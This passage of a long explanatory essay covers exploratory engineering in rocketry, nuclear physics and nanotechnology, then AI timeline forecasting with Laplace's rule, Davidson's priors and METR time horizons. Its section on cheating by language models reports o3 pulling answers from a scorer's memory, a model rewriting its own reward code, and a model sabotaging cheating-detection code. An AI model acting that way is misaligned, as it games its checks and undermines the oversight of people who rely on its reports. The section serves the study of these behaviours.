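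By 1930, people had good grounds for believing that orbital rockets were buildable as well as possible in principle, although no rocket had come close to reaching orbit. A doubter who insisted on seeing a satellite first would have been making what Yudkowsky later called a demand for particular proof. But nobody could work out from Tsiolkovsky's equation how to stop an engine from shaking itself apart, how to steer, or whether any government would pay for a launch. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. Two months later, the first American attempt, whose engineers had used the same equation, rose about a metre, fell back and exploded.

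### A bomb estimate that was eighty times too low

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, made a similar argument with much less reliable numbers. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether anyone could make a bomb from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. In a lump smaller than the critical mass, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this chain reaction to continue.

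Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams, a sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres. The accepted figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times as much. Nobody had yet separated enough uranium-235 to measure how readily fast neutrons split it, so they assumed that nearly every collision would split a nucleus. That assumption made their radius about four times too small. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, this error alone made the mass more than sixty times too small. They also assumed the metal was less dense than it is.

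They were nevertheless right that a bomb was feasible. By 1941 the British government committee studying their idea estimated the amount needed at 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms). The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. An aircraft could carry that much, and a very large industrial project could produce it. If the critical mass had been 50 tonnes, the laws of physics would have been the same, but no aircraft of the time could have lifted the bomb and no country could have made the material during the war.

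By Drexler's standard the memorandum was careless, because it filled a gap in the measurements with a guess that favoured its conclusion. The conclusion would still hold if the guess were wrong by a factor of eighty, but not by a factor of eighty thousand. Turing's conclusion also held, although his estimate of how long a conversational program would have to be was wrong by a factor of thousands. A reader can judge such an argument by asking which of its numbers nobody has measured, and how wrong each could be before the conclusion changed.

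### Molecular manufacturing

Drexler applied his method most fully to factories that would build things from individual molecules. He developed the analysis in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and then in *Nanosystems*. Tiny arms and conveyor belts made of stiff, diamond-like material would press reactive molecules together at chosen points. A short review by Open Philanthropy lists the performance he thought achievable. Each device would place molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

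A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At a million operations a second, one device performs 10¹⁰ operations in 10,000 seconds, so if each operation adds one atom, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to assemble a kilogram in that time. Drexler expected such factories to make their own equipment and to double it in the same 10,000 seconds.

Nobody disputes that molecular machines can exist, because living cells are full of them. The ribosome, for example, builds proteins by joining amino acids in a specified order. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, accepted this in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He also found no obvious errors in Drexler's book and no obvious breach of physical law, but he had doubts about the particular kind of machine it proposed.

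Drexler's parts resemble ordinary gears and bearings, but they are so small that some forces matter far more. Shrinking a cube's sides by a factor of a million gives it a million times as much surface relative to its volume. Attraction between surfaces is negligible in a car's gearbox but may make molecular gears stick. Heat also keeps small parts in constant motion. Cells use this motion, with soft molecules that change shape as water molecules strike them, whereas Drexler's machines have to resist it. The ribosome therefore supports the claim that molecular factories are possible, but gives much less support to Drexler's design. The brain is similarly limited as evidence that any particular AI program would work.

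An engineer can calculate some of these effects. The typical distance that heat displaces a springy part is:

displacement = √(thermal energy / stiffness)

At room temperature, thermal energy is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which displaces a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A sufficiently stiff arm could therefore put an atom in the right place despite thermal motion. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thinks Drexler had already rigorously addressed Jones's worries about position and error correction.

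The calculation works only for parts that someone has specified. Jones's more serious complaint was that many vital components of *Nanosystems* remained "black boxes". The whole scheme also depends on chemical steps at the tip of the arm. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, commented under the post that Drexler had not examined in enough detail whether those steps would work.

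Chris Phoenix, a leading advocate of Drexler's ideas, thought scientists who talked like this were avoiding their duty. In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, he wrote that a scientist should look for specific mistakes in the calculations and, on finding none, should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is a fair answer to someone who declares the machines impossible, but it is a poor answer to Jones because he did not. Scientists can't find mistakes in calculations that haven't been done, so the absence of known errors is reassuring only about the parts Drexler worked out.

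The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) examined the question for the US Congress. It explained why the error rate matters in any process that cannot correct its own mistakes. If each step goes wrong once in a million times, an object with a million parts has a 37 per cent chance of being perfect, but one with ten million parts has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. Factories avoid this problem by removing bad components before using them. Drexler had proposed ways of keeping errors rare, and according to Open Philanthropy the committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations. The committee still concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. In a summary that The New Atlantis reprinted, Drexler agreed that the committee had found theoretical calculation insufficient.

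The engineers who studied spaceflight had better data than Drexler. They had burned the fuels and tested samples of the metal until they broke, and Robert Goddard had flown a small liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. Drexler's physics was about as secure as theirs, but many of the reactions his machines would depend on had never been measured.

### What people have built since

Rintamaki, who hopes to build such machines himself, divides the work into five stages. The first is to use a mechanical tool to cause a chemical reaction at a chosen place, and he counts only this stage as complete. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back by mechanical force. The remaining stages are a three-dimensional structure built this way, a motor,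 an assembler that can build other machines, and an object large enough to see. As of 2024, according to Rintamaki, no one had made even the motor, and few experiments on the subject had been published.

It is unclear how much this slow progress counts against Drexler, because few people have tried to build what he proposed. Around 2010 The New Atlantis reported that none of the money in the large federal nanotechnology programme had gone to the experiments that the National Research Council recommended. Open Philanthropy found that Drexler blamed the delay on a lack of agreement about what was feasible and how to proceed, while Jones blamed it mainly on the difficulty of the science. The missing motor is weak evidence against feasibility if Drexler is right, and somewhat stronger evidence if Jones is. Sceptical funders are unlikely to pay for the experiments that would help decide between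 the two explanations.

Robin Hanson was a more sympathetic critic. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he called Drexler one of his heroes and accepted that physical law allows the factories. He objected that Drexler then wrote as if they would arrive suddenly, and perhaps soon. A mature factory might double its equipment in hours, but that doesn't show how long people will take to build the first one. Hanson guessed in 2013 that the world had made 10 to 30 per cent of the necessary progress in 27 years, without speeding up, and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant rate, his percentages imply somewhat less, about 60 to 240 years. His objection doesn't depend on these figures, because Drexler's method does not produce dates, and Drexler must have based his expectation of an early arrival on something else.

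### An ideal agent and its reward

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard tried to extend Drexler's method to thinking machines. They argued that ordinary safety testing lacks foresight, because engineers can test only systems that already exist. They proposed using the mathematics of machines' design to work out how whole classes of future machines would behave.

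AIXI is an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions to maximise its total reward. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more.

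Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. Pressing a red button would earn 1 point, but only if the shorter program is right. Pressing a blue button would earn 10 points, but only if the longer one is right. The expected rewards are 8/9 of a point for red and 10/9 for blue, so AIXI presses the blue one. It applies the same reasoning to long sequences of actions in every world it can't yet rule out.

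Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could complete the full calculation, however long it ran. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore used finite versions. One approximation has learned to play Pac-Man, but they acknowledged that some experts see no route from there to human-level AI. They also admitted stretching Drexler's definition. Unlike the rocket calculation, which supports a claim about what people could build, results about AIXI support a claim about how an agent of this form would behave if someone built it.

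The best known of these results comes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who asked in 2011 what such agents would do if they could alter their own inputs. A cleaning robot might, for example, clean ten rooms a day and receive a point whenever a counter registers a clean room. If it spent two days rewiring the counter, it could then receive 100 points a day. Over thirty days, cleaning would earn 300 points and rewiring would earn 2,800. A robot that maximises registered points, and understands the counter well enough to see this option, will rewire it. Ring and Orseau showed that several kinds of advanced agent would take control of their inputs in this way. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare them to rats that, in experiments in the 1950s, pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains and neglected even to eat.

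Other designs avoid the problem. Ring and Orseau found that an agent which seeks knowledge has no use for inputs it has faked, since it learns nothing new from them. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent could also avoid faking its inputs if it had some prior knowledge of its surroundings and judged outcomes by its own model of the world instead of by a reward signal. A cleaning robot of this type would foresee that rewiring the counter would leave the rooms dirty. The theory therefore identifies the design features that lead a machine to seize its reward, rather than predicting that every advanced machine will do so. A builder can use that knowledge before the machine exists.

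### Cheating by language models

The behaviour of language models can now be compared with the theory. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer it had already computed, and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no every time. o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks and in fewer than 1 per cent on another. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the first set. This fits Ring and Orseau's reasoning that an agent must understand where its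 reward comes from before it can interfere with it.

The resemblance is incomplete because o3 manipulated a score in these tests but received no reward. An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), is a closer match. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, progressing from flattery of a user's political views to more serious forms, then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the special training never did so in 100,000. A trained network can therefore seize its reward, but this was rare even after training that rewarded cheating.

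These cases also have a more ordinary explanation. Ring and Orseau's agents are designed to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training doesn't necessarily give a model that goal. It strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, much as a dog may learn to sit without planning to get biscuits. A model that learned some tricks in training and a model that has reward as its goal could both have cheated on METR's tasks. Since either hypothesis makes the cheating likely, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The observations confirm that strong optimisation finds the weaknesses in a score, which engineers already knew from much simpler programs, but they are only weak additional evidence that future systems will behave like AIXI.

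Researchers also found things that nobody had derived from AIXI. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the other misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating. Nothing in a mathematical theory of reward-maximising agents suggests that remedy, which depends on what a network has learned from human writing about cheating.

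### Learning from early systems

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, had predicted that most of the useful knowledge would come in this way. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he and Muehlhauser first disagreed about what an intelligent machine is. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. He didn't count AIXI as intelligent because it has unlimited resources, and he said that hardly anything Muehlhauser had written about it applied to Wang's own system, NARS, or to most other projects. Wang also expected an adaptive machine's goals to change with experience, so people would have to make it safe mainly by educating it. He thought they would learn how to do that mostly by "interacting with baby AGIs".

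Muehlhauser replied that his definition of intelligence, the efficient use of resources to achieve goals, covered Wang's machines as well as AIXI. He accepted that an agent's intermediate goals would change, but thought an advanced agent would protect its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He also listed problems people could study without a machine, such as how to work out what humans want.

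A theorem about one kind of machine doesn't automatically apply to the other, even though Muehlhauser's definition covers both. Ring and Orseau's result holds for agents that maximise a reward signal, so anyone applying it to NARS or a language model has to show that the system is such an agent. Wang's objection is strongest here. Later experiments mostly support his view of where detailed knowledge comes from, since Denison's and MacDiarmid's findings both required a trained model. They give less support to his view of the value of theory. Ring and Orseau had described reward tampering thirteen years before Denison and colleagues tested for it, so the researchers knew what to look for.

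### Whether AI has a rocket equation

Drexler's method starts from well-tested theory, so its use in AI depends on whether the field has any. Turing's results on what computers can and cannot calculate are mathematical proofs, which makes them more certain than any physics. But they apply equally to a pocket calculator with enough memory and to a machine that can run a company, so an engineer can't use them to decide which program to write.

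Theories of learning are more directly relevant. Theorists usually calculate how badly a program might do on new examples from how well it fits the old ones and how flexible it is. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image-recognition networks could memorise random labels for photographs. By the usual calculations, networks that flexible should do badly on new photographs, yet they do well when trained on real labels. Researchers have since proposed many explanations but have not agreed on one that gives reliable predictions for large models.

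The nearest thing to Tsiolkovsky's equation is a scaling law, a formula that engineers fit to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022. It predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, from N, the number of adjustable values in the model, and D, the number of pieces of text in its training:

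loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten, which takes a hundred times as much computing, lowers the loss to about 1.81. Companies use such formulas to plan very expensive training runs, so the formulas have passed some demanding tests. But nobody can deduce from a loss of 1.81 whether a model could do a lawyer's job, whereas an engineer can tell from a rocket's final speed whether it will reach orbit. The rocket equation also follows from the conservation of momentum, which experiments have confirmed in every setting tested. The numbers in the scaling law come only from fitting past runs, and another team that refitted the published data in 2024 got noticeably different ones.

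Brain emulation resembles exploratory engineering more closely, because researchers start with a physical system that already works and estimate what hardware would reproduce it. But Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates differ by 25 powers of ten, depending on how much of the brain's detail matters. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong by a factor of eighty and still reach the right conclusion. The range for brain emulation is too wide to settle whether it is feasible, because it includes both a computer that exists and one that nobody could ever build.

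## How far existing knowledge can date the arrival of AI

Two people can agree that physics allows human-level AI and still differ by thousands of years about when it will come, as Yudkowsky and Aaronson did in a 2009 video conversation, later transcribed by MIRI volunteers. Aaronson, then an assistant professor at MIT, thought that computers cleverer than people were compatible with the laws of physics as he understood them, and saw no reason in principle why they should not eventually exist. He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's claim that they would exist in the "not-too-distant future". Yudkowsky expected AI within one to ten decades, probably nearer one than ten, whereas Aaronson guessed a few thousand years.

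Aaronson based his guess on the first fifty years of AI research. According to a famous story from the 1960s, researchers had treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate. They later realised that anyone building an intelligent machine is competing with a billion years of evolution. His figure was rough, and he thought the wait might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. People whose judgement he respected expected AI within decades, but their reasons had not persuaded him to change his mind.

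Yudkowsky compared the guess with the whole history of science. If Aaronson was right, the progress still needed was four to six times the progress made since Galileo, and Aaronson confirmed that he meant this. People had been building serious computers for only about 65 years, and Yudkowsky found it odd to conclude from such a short record that a hundred times as much work might remain. When Yudkowsky asked, Aaronson found it plausible that after 5,000 years people could have superconducting computers the size of the moon and still be unable to get human-level intelligence out of them.

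Yudkowsky then suggested that AI felt extremely hard to Aaronson, so he had named a length of time that sounded equally impressive rather than making an estimate. Aaronson said this was basically correct, and that he had given a number mainly because Yudkowsky asked for one. He was willing to use Bayes' rule where he understood the possibilities, but not for a question like this one. They agreed that an argument over when a future event will happen is largely a "battle of the priors".

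### Feeling that a problem is hard

Aaronson had given fuller reasons in *The Singularity Is Far*, a 2008 blog post. He wrote that theoretical computer scientists get used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, and learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of their predecessors could not have said anything useful about when a proof would come. This is a good reason not to give a date, but it counts against "millennia" as much as against "decades". Aaronson said he would guess "many more centuries or millennia" only if forced at gunpoint.

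Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be confident that there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understands AI that well. Yudkowsky added that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, even when they were only five years off. Wilbur Wright admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

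Those examples are all things that people succeeded in building. Since the 1950s, engineers have expected useful power from nuclear fusion within a few decades. A feeling that something is hard or easy can be wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this in his reply, describing people's ability to predict the timing of AI as very poor "one way or the other". His own range of one to ten decades therefore needed some other support.

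Michael Vassar, another reader, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. This is only a weak reason to doubt Aaronson's figure. As Yudkowsky remarked in the conversation, nobody has yet had a thousand years of science, so no scientific project could have taken that long and finished.

### Writing the prior down

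A forecaster can replace the feeling with an explicit rule, which at least lets other people see what she has assumed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised one such rule to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. A forecaster who applies it to AI treats each year of research as an attempt that succeeds with the same unknown chance, p. She assumes that, before the first attempt, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

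For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values of p gives:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that m more years will fail, once n have failed already:

chance of m more failures = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Most histories of AI begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 there had been 70 years without human-level AI, so the chance of another 20 is 71 / 91, or 78 per cent. That leaves a 22 per cent chance of success within those 20 years.

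Under this rule the chance of success reaches one half when m is n + 1, so a forecaster should always expect AI to take about as long again as it has already taken. The median estimate was therefore 2063 in 2009 and 2097 in 2026. Yudkowsky pointed out a similar pattern in Aaronson's position. He said that if someone literally spreads belief evenly over the number of zeros, and AI then takes another fifty years, that person will still be predicting another hundred years two days before it arrives. Aaronson answered that he did not mean it literally, because no probability distribution covers all exponents equally. But any rule that counts only failures has the same weakness, since it treats a year in which researchers almost succeeded the same as a year in which they made no progress.

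The 22 per cent also depends on when the count starts. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried starting the count in 1800, during the Industrial Revolution, and in 2000, when hardware comparable to a brain arguably became affordable. The table applies the rule to these dates and to 2012, when neural networks first did well at labelling photographs.

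| Counting starts | Years without success by 2026 | Chance of success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 8% |
| 1956 | 70 | 22% |
| 2000 | 26 | 43% |
| 2012 | 14 | 57% |

A starting date is reasonable if failures before it reveal little about the chance of success after it. Someone who chooses 2000 is claiming that earlier machines were too weak to succeed, whatever program they ran. That may well be true, but it comes from a theory about how much computation intelligence needs, which the rule doesn't supply.

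Counting attempts in months instead of years barely changes the forecast that counts from 1956, because 840 failed months followed by 240 more attempts also gives 22 per cent. The forecast changes much more if each attempt is a year of one researcher's work, because the number of researchers has grown. If the next 20 years bring three times as much research as all the earlier years together, the chance of success is about three in four. Counting this way, Davidson put the chance of success by 2036 at 71 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when he counted calendar years.

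### Davidson's correction

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule was that its early forecasts are far too optimistic. Someone who had used it in 1956 would have given AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The later forecasts are also too high, because the calculation counts only the run of failures as a reason for doubt.

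He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1 in N, the simplest version of his formula becomes:

chance of m more failures = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred an N of 300 for calendar years. After 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, the chance of failure in all of the next 16 years was 363 / 379, which left about a 4 per cent chance of success by 2036.

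To choose N, he compared AI with several groups of past technologies. One group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. Another was developments that transformed work and society, which are rare. He concluded that the first-year chance was probably between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but called all of these arguments fairly weak.

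When the first-year chance is this low, later failures hardly change the estimate. If someone starts at 1 in 300, 64 failures should lower her estimate for the next year only to 1 in 364. Davidson inferred that anyone who put the chance of AI by 2036 well below 5 per cent must have expected, before research began, that AI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Aaronson's guess therefore depends much more on his view of the problem's difficulty than on fifty years without success.

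Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research and by the amount of computing used to develop AI. Since he expected both to grow quickly, these versions gave central estimates of 8 and 15 per cent by 2036. He then combined these two versions with the earlier one, giving each an initial weight of 30 per cent and reserving 10 per cent for the possibility that AI is impossible. This gave an 8 per cent chance by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition. He also set a high bar for AI, since the programs had to do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to hire one.

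Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains Davidson's model as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same chance of success. One reader of the copy on LessWrong argued that the method was useless because research doesn't have a clear first trial, let alone one whose chance of success reveals anything about all the later ones. Davidson had expected this complaint and tested a different model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain can't rule out that only one does.

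Davidson excluded evidence about how close existing systems were to human-level AI and how quickly they were improving. He acknowledged that some people considered this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far less capable than people. Since then, language models have passed Turing's test and earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, so including this evidence would no longer clearly lower the estimates and might raise them.

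Suppose someone accepts Davidson's 8 per cent and thinks that such achievements are five times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Her odds rise from 8:92 to 40:92, a probability of about 30 per cent. If she thinks they are only twice as likely, her probability rises to about 15 per cent. She now has little need to argue about what was reasonable in 1956, but she has to decide how much she can infer from an Olympiad medal about AI's ability to do other intellectual work.

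### Which past cases resemble AI

Davidson's estimate depends on his reference classes, the sets of past cases he compared AI to. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust such comparisons when something new was involved.

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published that year in IEEE Spectrum, compared AI with earlier changes in the growth of the economy. During about two million years of hunting and gathering, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Hunting lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, while industry had already completed ten. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition is overdue. Hanson also considered the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans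 appeared, and therefore expected the next transition by about 2075. At his round figure of 15 years per doubling, the six more doublings needed to reach 16 would take until almost 2100.

The pattern rests on very few cases and does not identify the cause of the next transition, so Hanson used a separate argument to identify it. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he reasoned that only an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labour could speed up the whole economy. Machine intelligence would do this, but radical nanotechnology would not, because it would mainly reduce manufacturing costs.

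Yudkowsky accepted such comparisons for some questions. A family that wants to know when its kitchen renovation will be finished should ask how long other renovations took instead of trusting the builder's plan. Engineers calculating the path of the first moon rocket can ignore such records because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. Yudkowsky thought AI was unlike either case. Human brains had produced all the economic growth in Hanson's data, and machines that did the research themselves would change the cause of the growth. Forecasters then had to reason about causes, he thought, and settle for loose conclusions. He later made a similar argument to Caplan, that a deeper generalization should override a surface one.

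Hanson replied that new theories are far too easy to invent, so he preferred the tested ideas of growth economics. Yudkowsky answered that many theories can pass the same test. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. This might depend on time, on rising investment or on the amount of thinking that engineers do. All three accounts fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts for a world in which the engineers are computer programs that run faster on every new chip.

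Yudkowsky also questioned Hanson's own model, in which computers replaced workers but their cost kept falling at a rate set outside the model. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add before the model no longer counted as tested. The question was fair because growth theory has a long record with human workers, but nobody has tested it on an economy in which machines do most of the thinking.

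Neither approach produced a firm date. Yudkowsky said he could defend a claim such as "things should speed up here", but not a claim that growth would double at a particular rate. Hanson thought there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that his historical pattern would not continue. According to Hanson's summary, they both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, even though progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. They differed modestly over how people would build it. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured programs that people wrote directly. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which fit neither description well.

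In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano returned to the dispute over past cases with Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano thought AI would develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology, through steady improvements that attract more and more investment. He said that Yudkowsky's picture fitted only nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could just as easily have mentioned the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. They were arguing mainly about how suddenly AI would change the world, but a forecaster who wants to date its arrival must also choose which past technologies to compare it with.

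They also disagreed about how to measure a sudden jump. In go, a stronger player gives a weaker one extra stones as a handicap, and go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Christiano first measured progress in stones and put DeepMind's programs about six years ahead of this trend. He then tried Elo ratings, which are based on the results of games. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for its extra hardware, his final guess was about ten. Yudkowsky warned that someone looking back can always find a measure that makes the past seem predictable. If experts can't agree whether a go program was six years early or ten, they will find it much harder to agree on how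 fast general intelligence is improving.

### METR's time horizons

Other forecasters extend trends in past measurements. The result depends on whether they measured the right thing. In the debate, Yudkowsky recalled that in 1988 Moravec had used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were bigger than Moravec had expected, but human-level AI had not arrived.

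METR measures what models can do with the hardware. It gives them tasks, mostly in programming and related research, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. This length, measured by how long a person takes, is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The model itself may finish much sooner.

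A long horizon can give a misleading impression of a model's reliability. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + t / 16). It would succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. This curve is invented, but an employer who needs reliable work will always have to give a model tasks shorter than its 50 per cent horizon.

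METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later measured horizons of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March. It also corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

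In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do most of the longest tasks in a test, the results can't show where it would begin to fail. METR also described the figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. These measurements therefore can't establish whether the trend has continued since the spring.

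Extending it anyway takes one line of arithmetic. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a month takes:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

METR's January report gives three doubling times, depending on how much of the record the fitted line covers.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | January 2028 |
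| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 301 days | January 2027 |

All three rows use the same measure, starting value and kind of curve, and differ only in which years of data they include. That choice moves the date by a year. The error in the starting value matters much less. If the true horizon in March was 20 per cent lower, the dates would be one or two months later. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the gap between the fastest and slowest forecasts grows to about two years.

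People who prefer the shorter record can argue that the causes of progress changed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Those who prefer the longer one can reply that a short run of fast progress is often temporary. Both sides have to judge which causes will continue, as in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate.

Recent results are closer to the trend from the shorter record. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's January table lists its horizon as one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared just under a year later, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The slowest of the three rates implies that the best models would have reached about 3.4 hours by then, and the fastest implies about 15. But METR calculated the fast rate in January 2026, from data covering most of the period between the two releases, so it was only partly a prediction.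 Later estimates have been slightly slower, at about four months per doubling. The UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's 80 per cent horizon. At that rate, going from 16 to 167 hours would take a little over 14 months.

Even knowing exactly when models will reach a month-long horizon wouldn't establish when human-level AI will arrive. METR's tasks come mainly from computing and have results that can be scored. A lawyer or a head teacher spends much of a month deciding what the task is, and may not learn for years whether she did it well. The trend is good evidence that models will handle longer programming projects. Using it to forecast human-level AI also requires an estimate of how closely AI's progress in other intellectual work will follow its progress in programming.

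### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. Assuming that it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Because the experts also allowed for AI not arriving this century, their two answers together imply only about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050.

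Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit them, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Its forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Anthropic, which sells such systems, expected a similar pace in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and said that in 2027 models might be able to do tasks that take a person weeks. Neither source gives a date for human-level AI in every field.

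Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a demanding conversation test, does well on a school maths exam and on puzzles about ambiguous sentences, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
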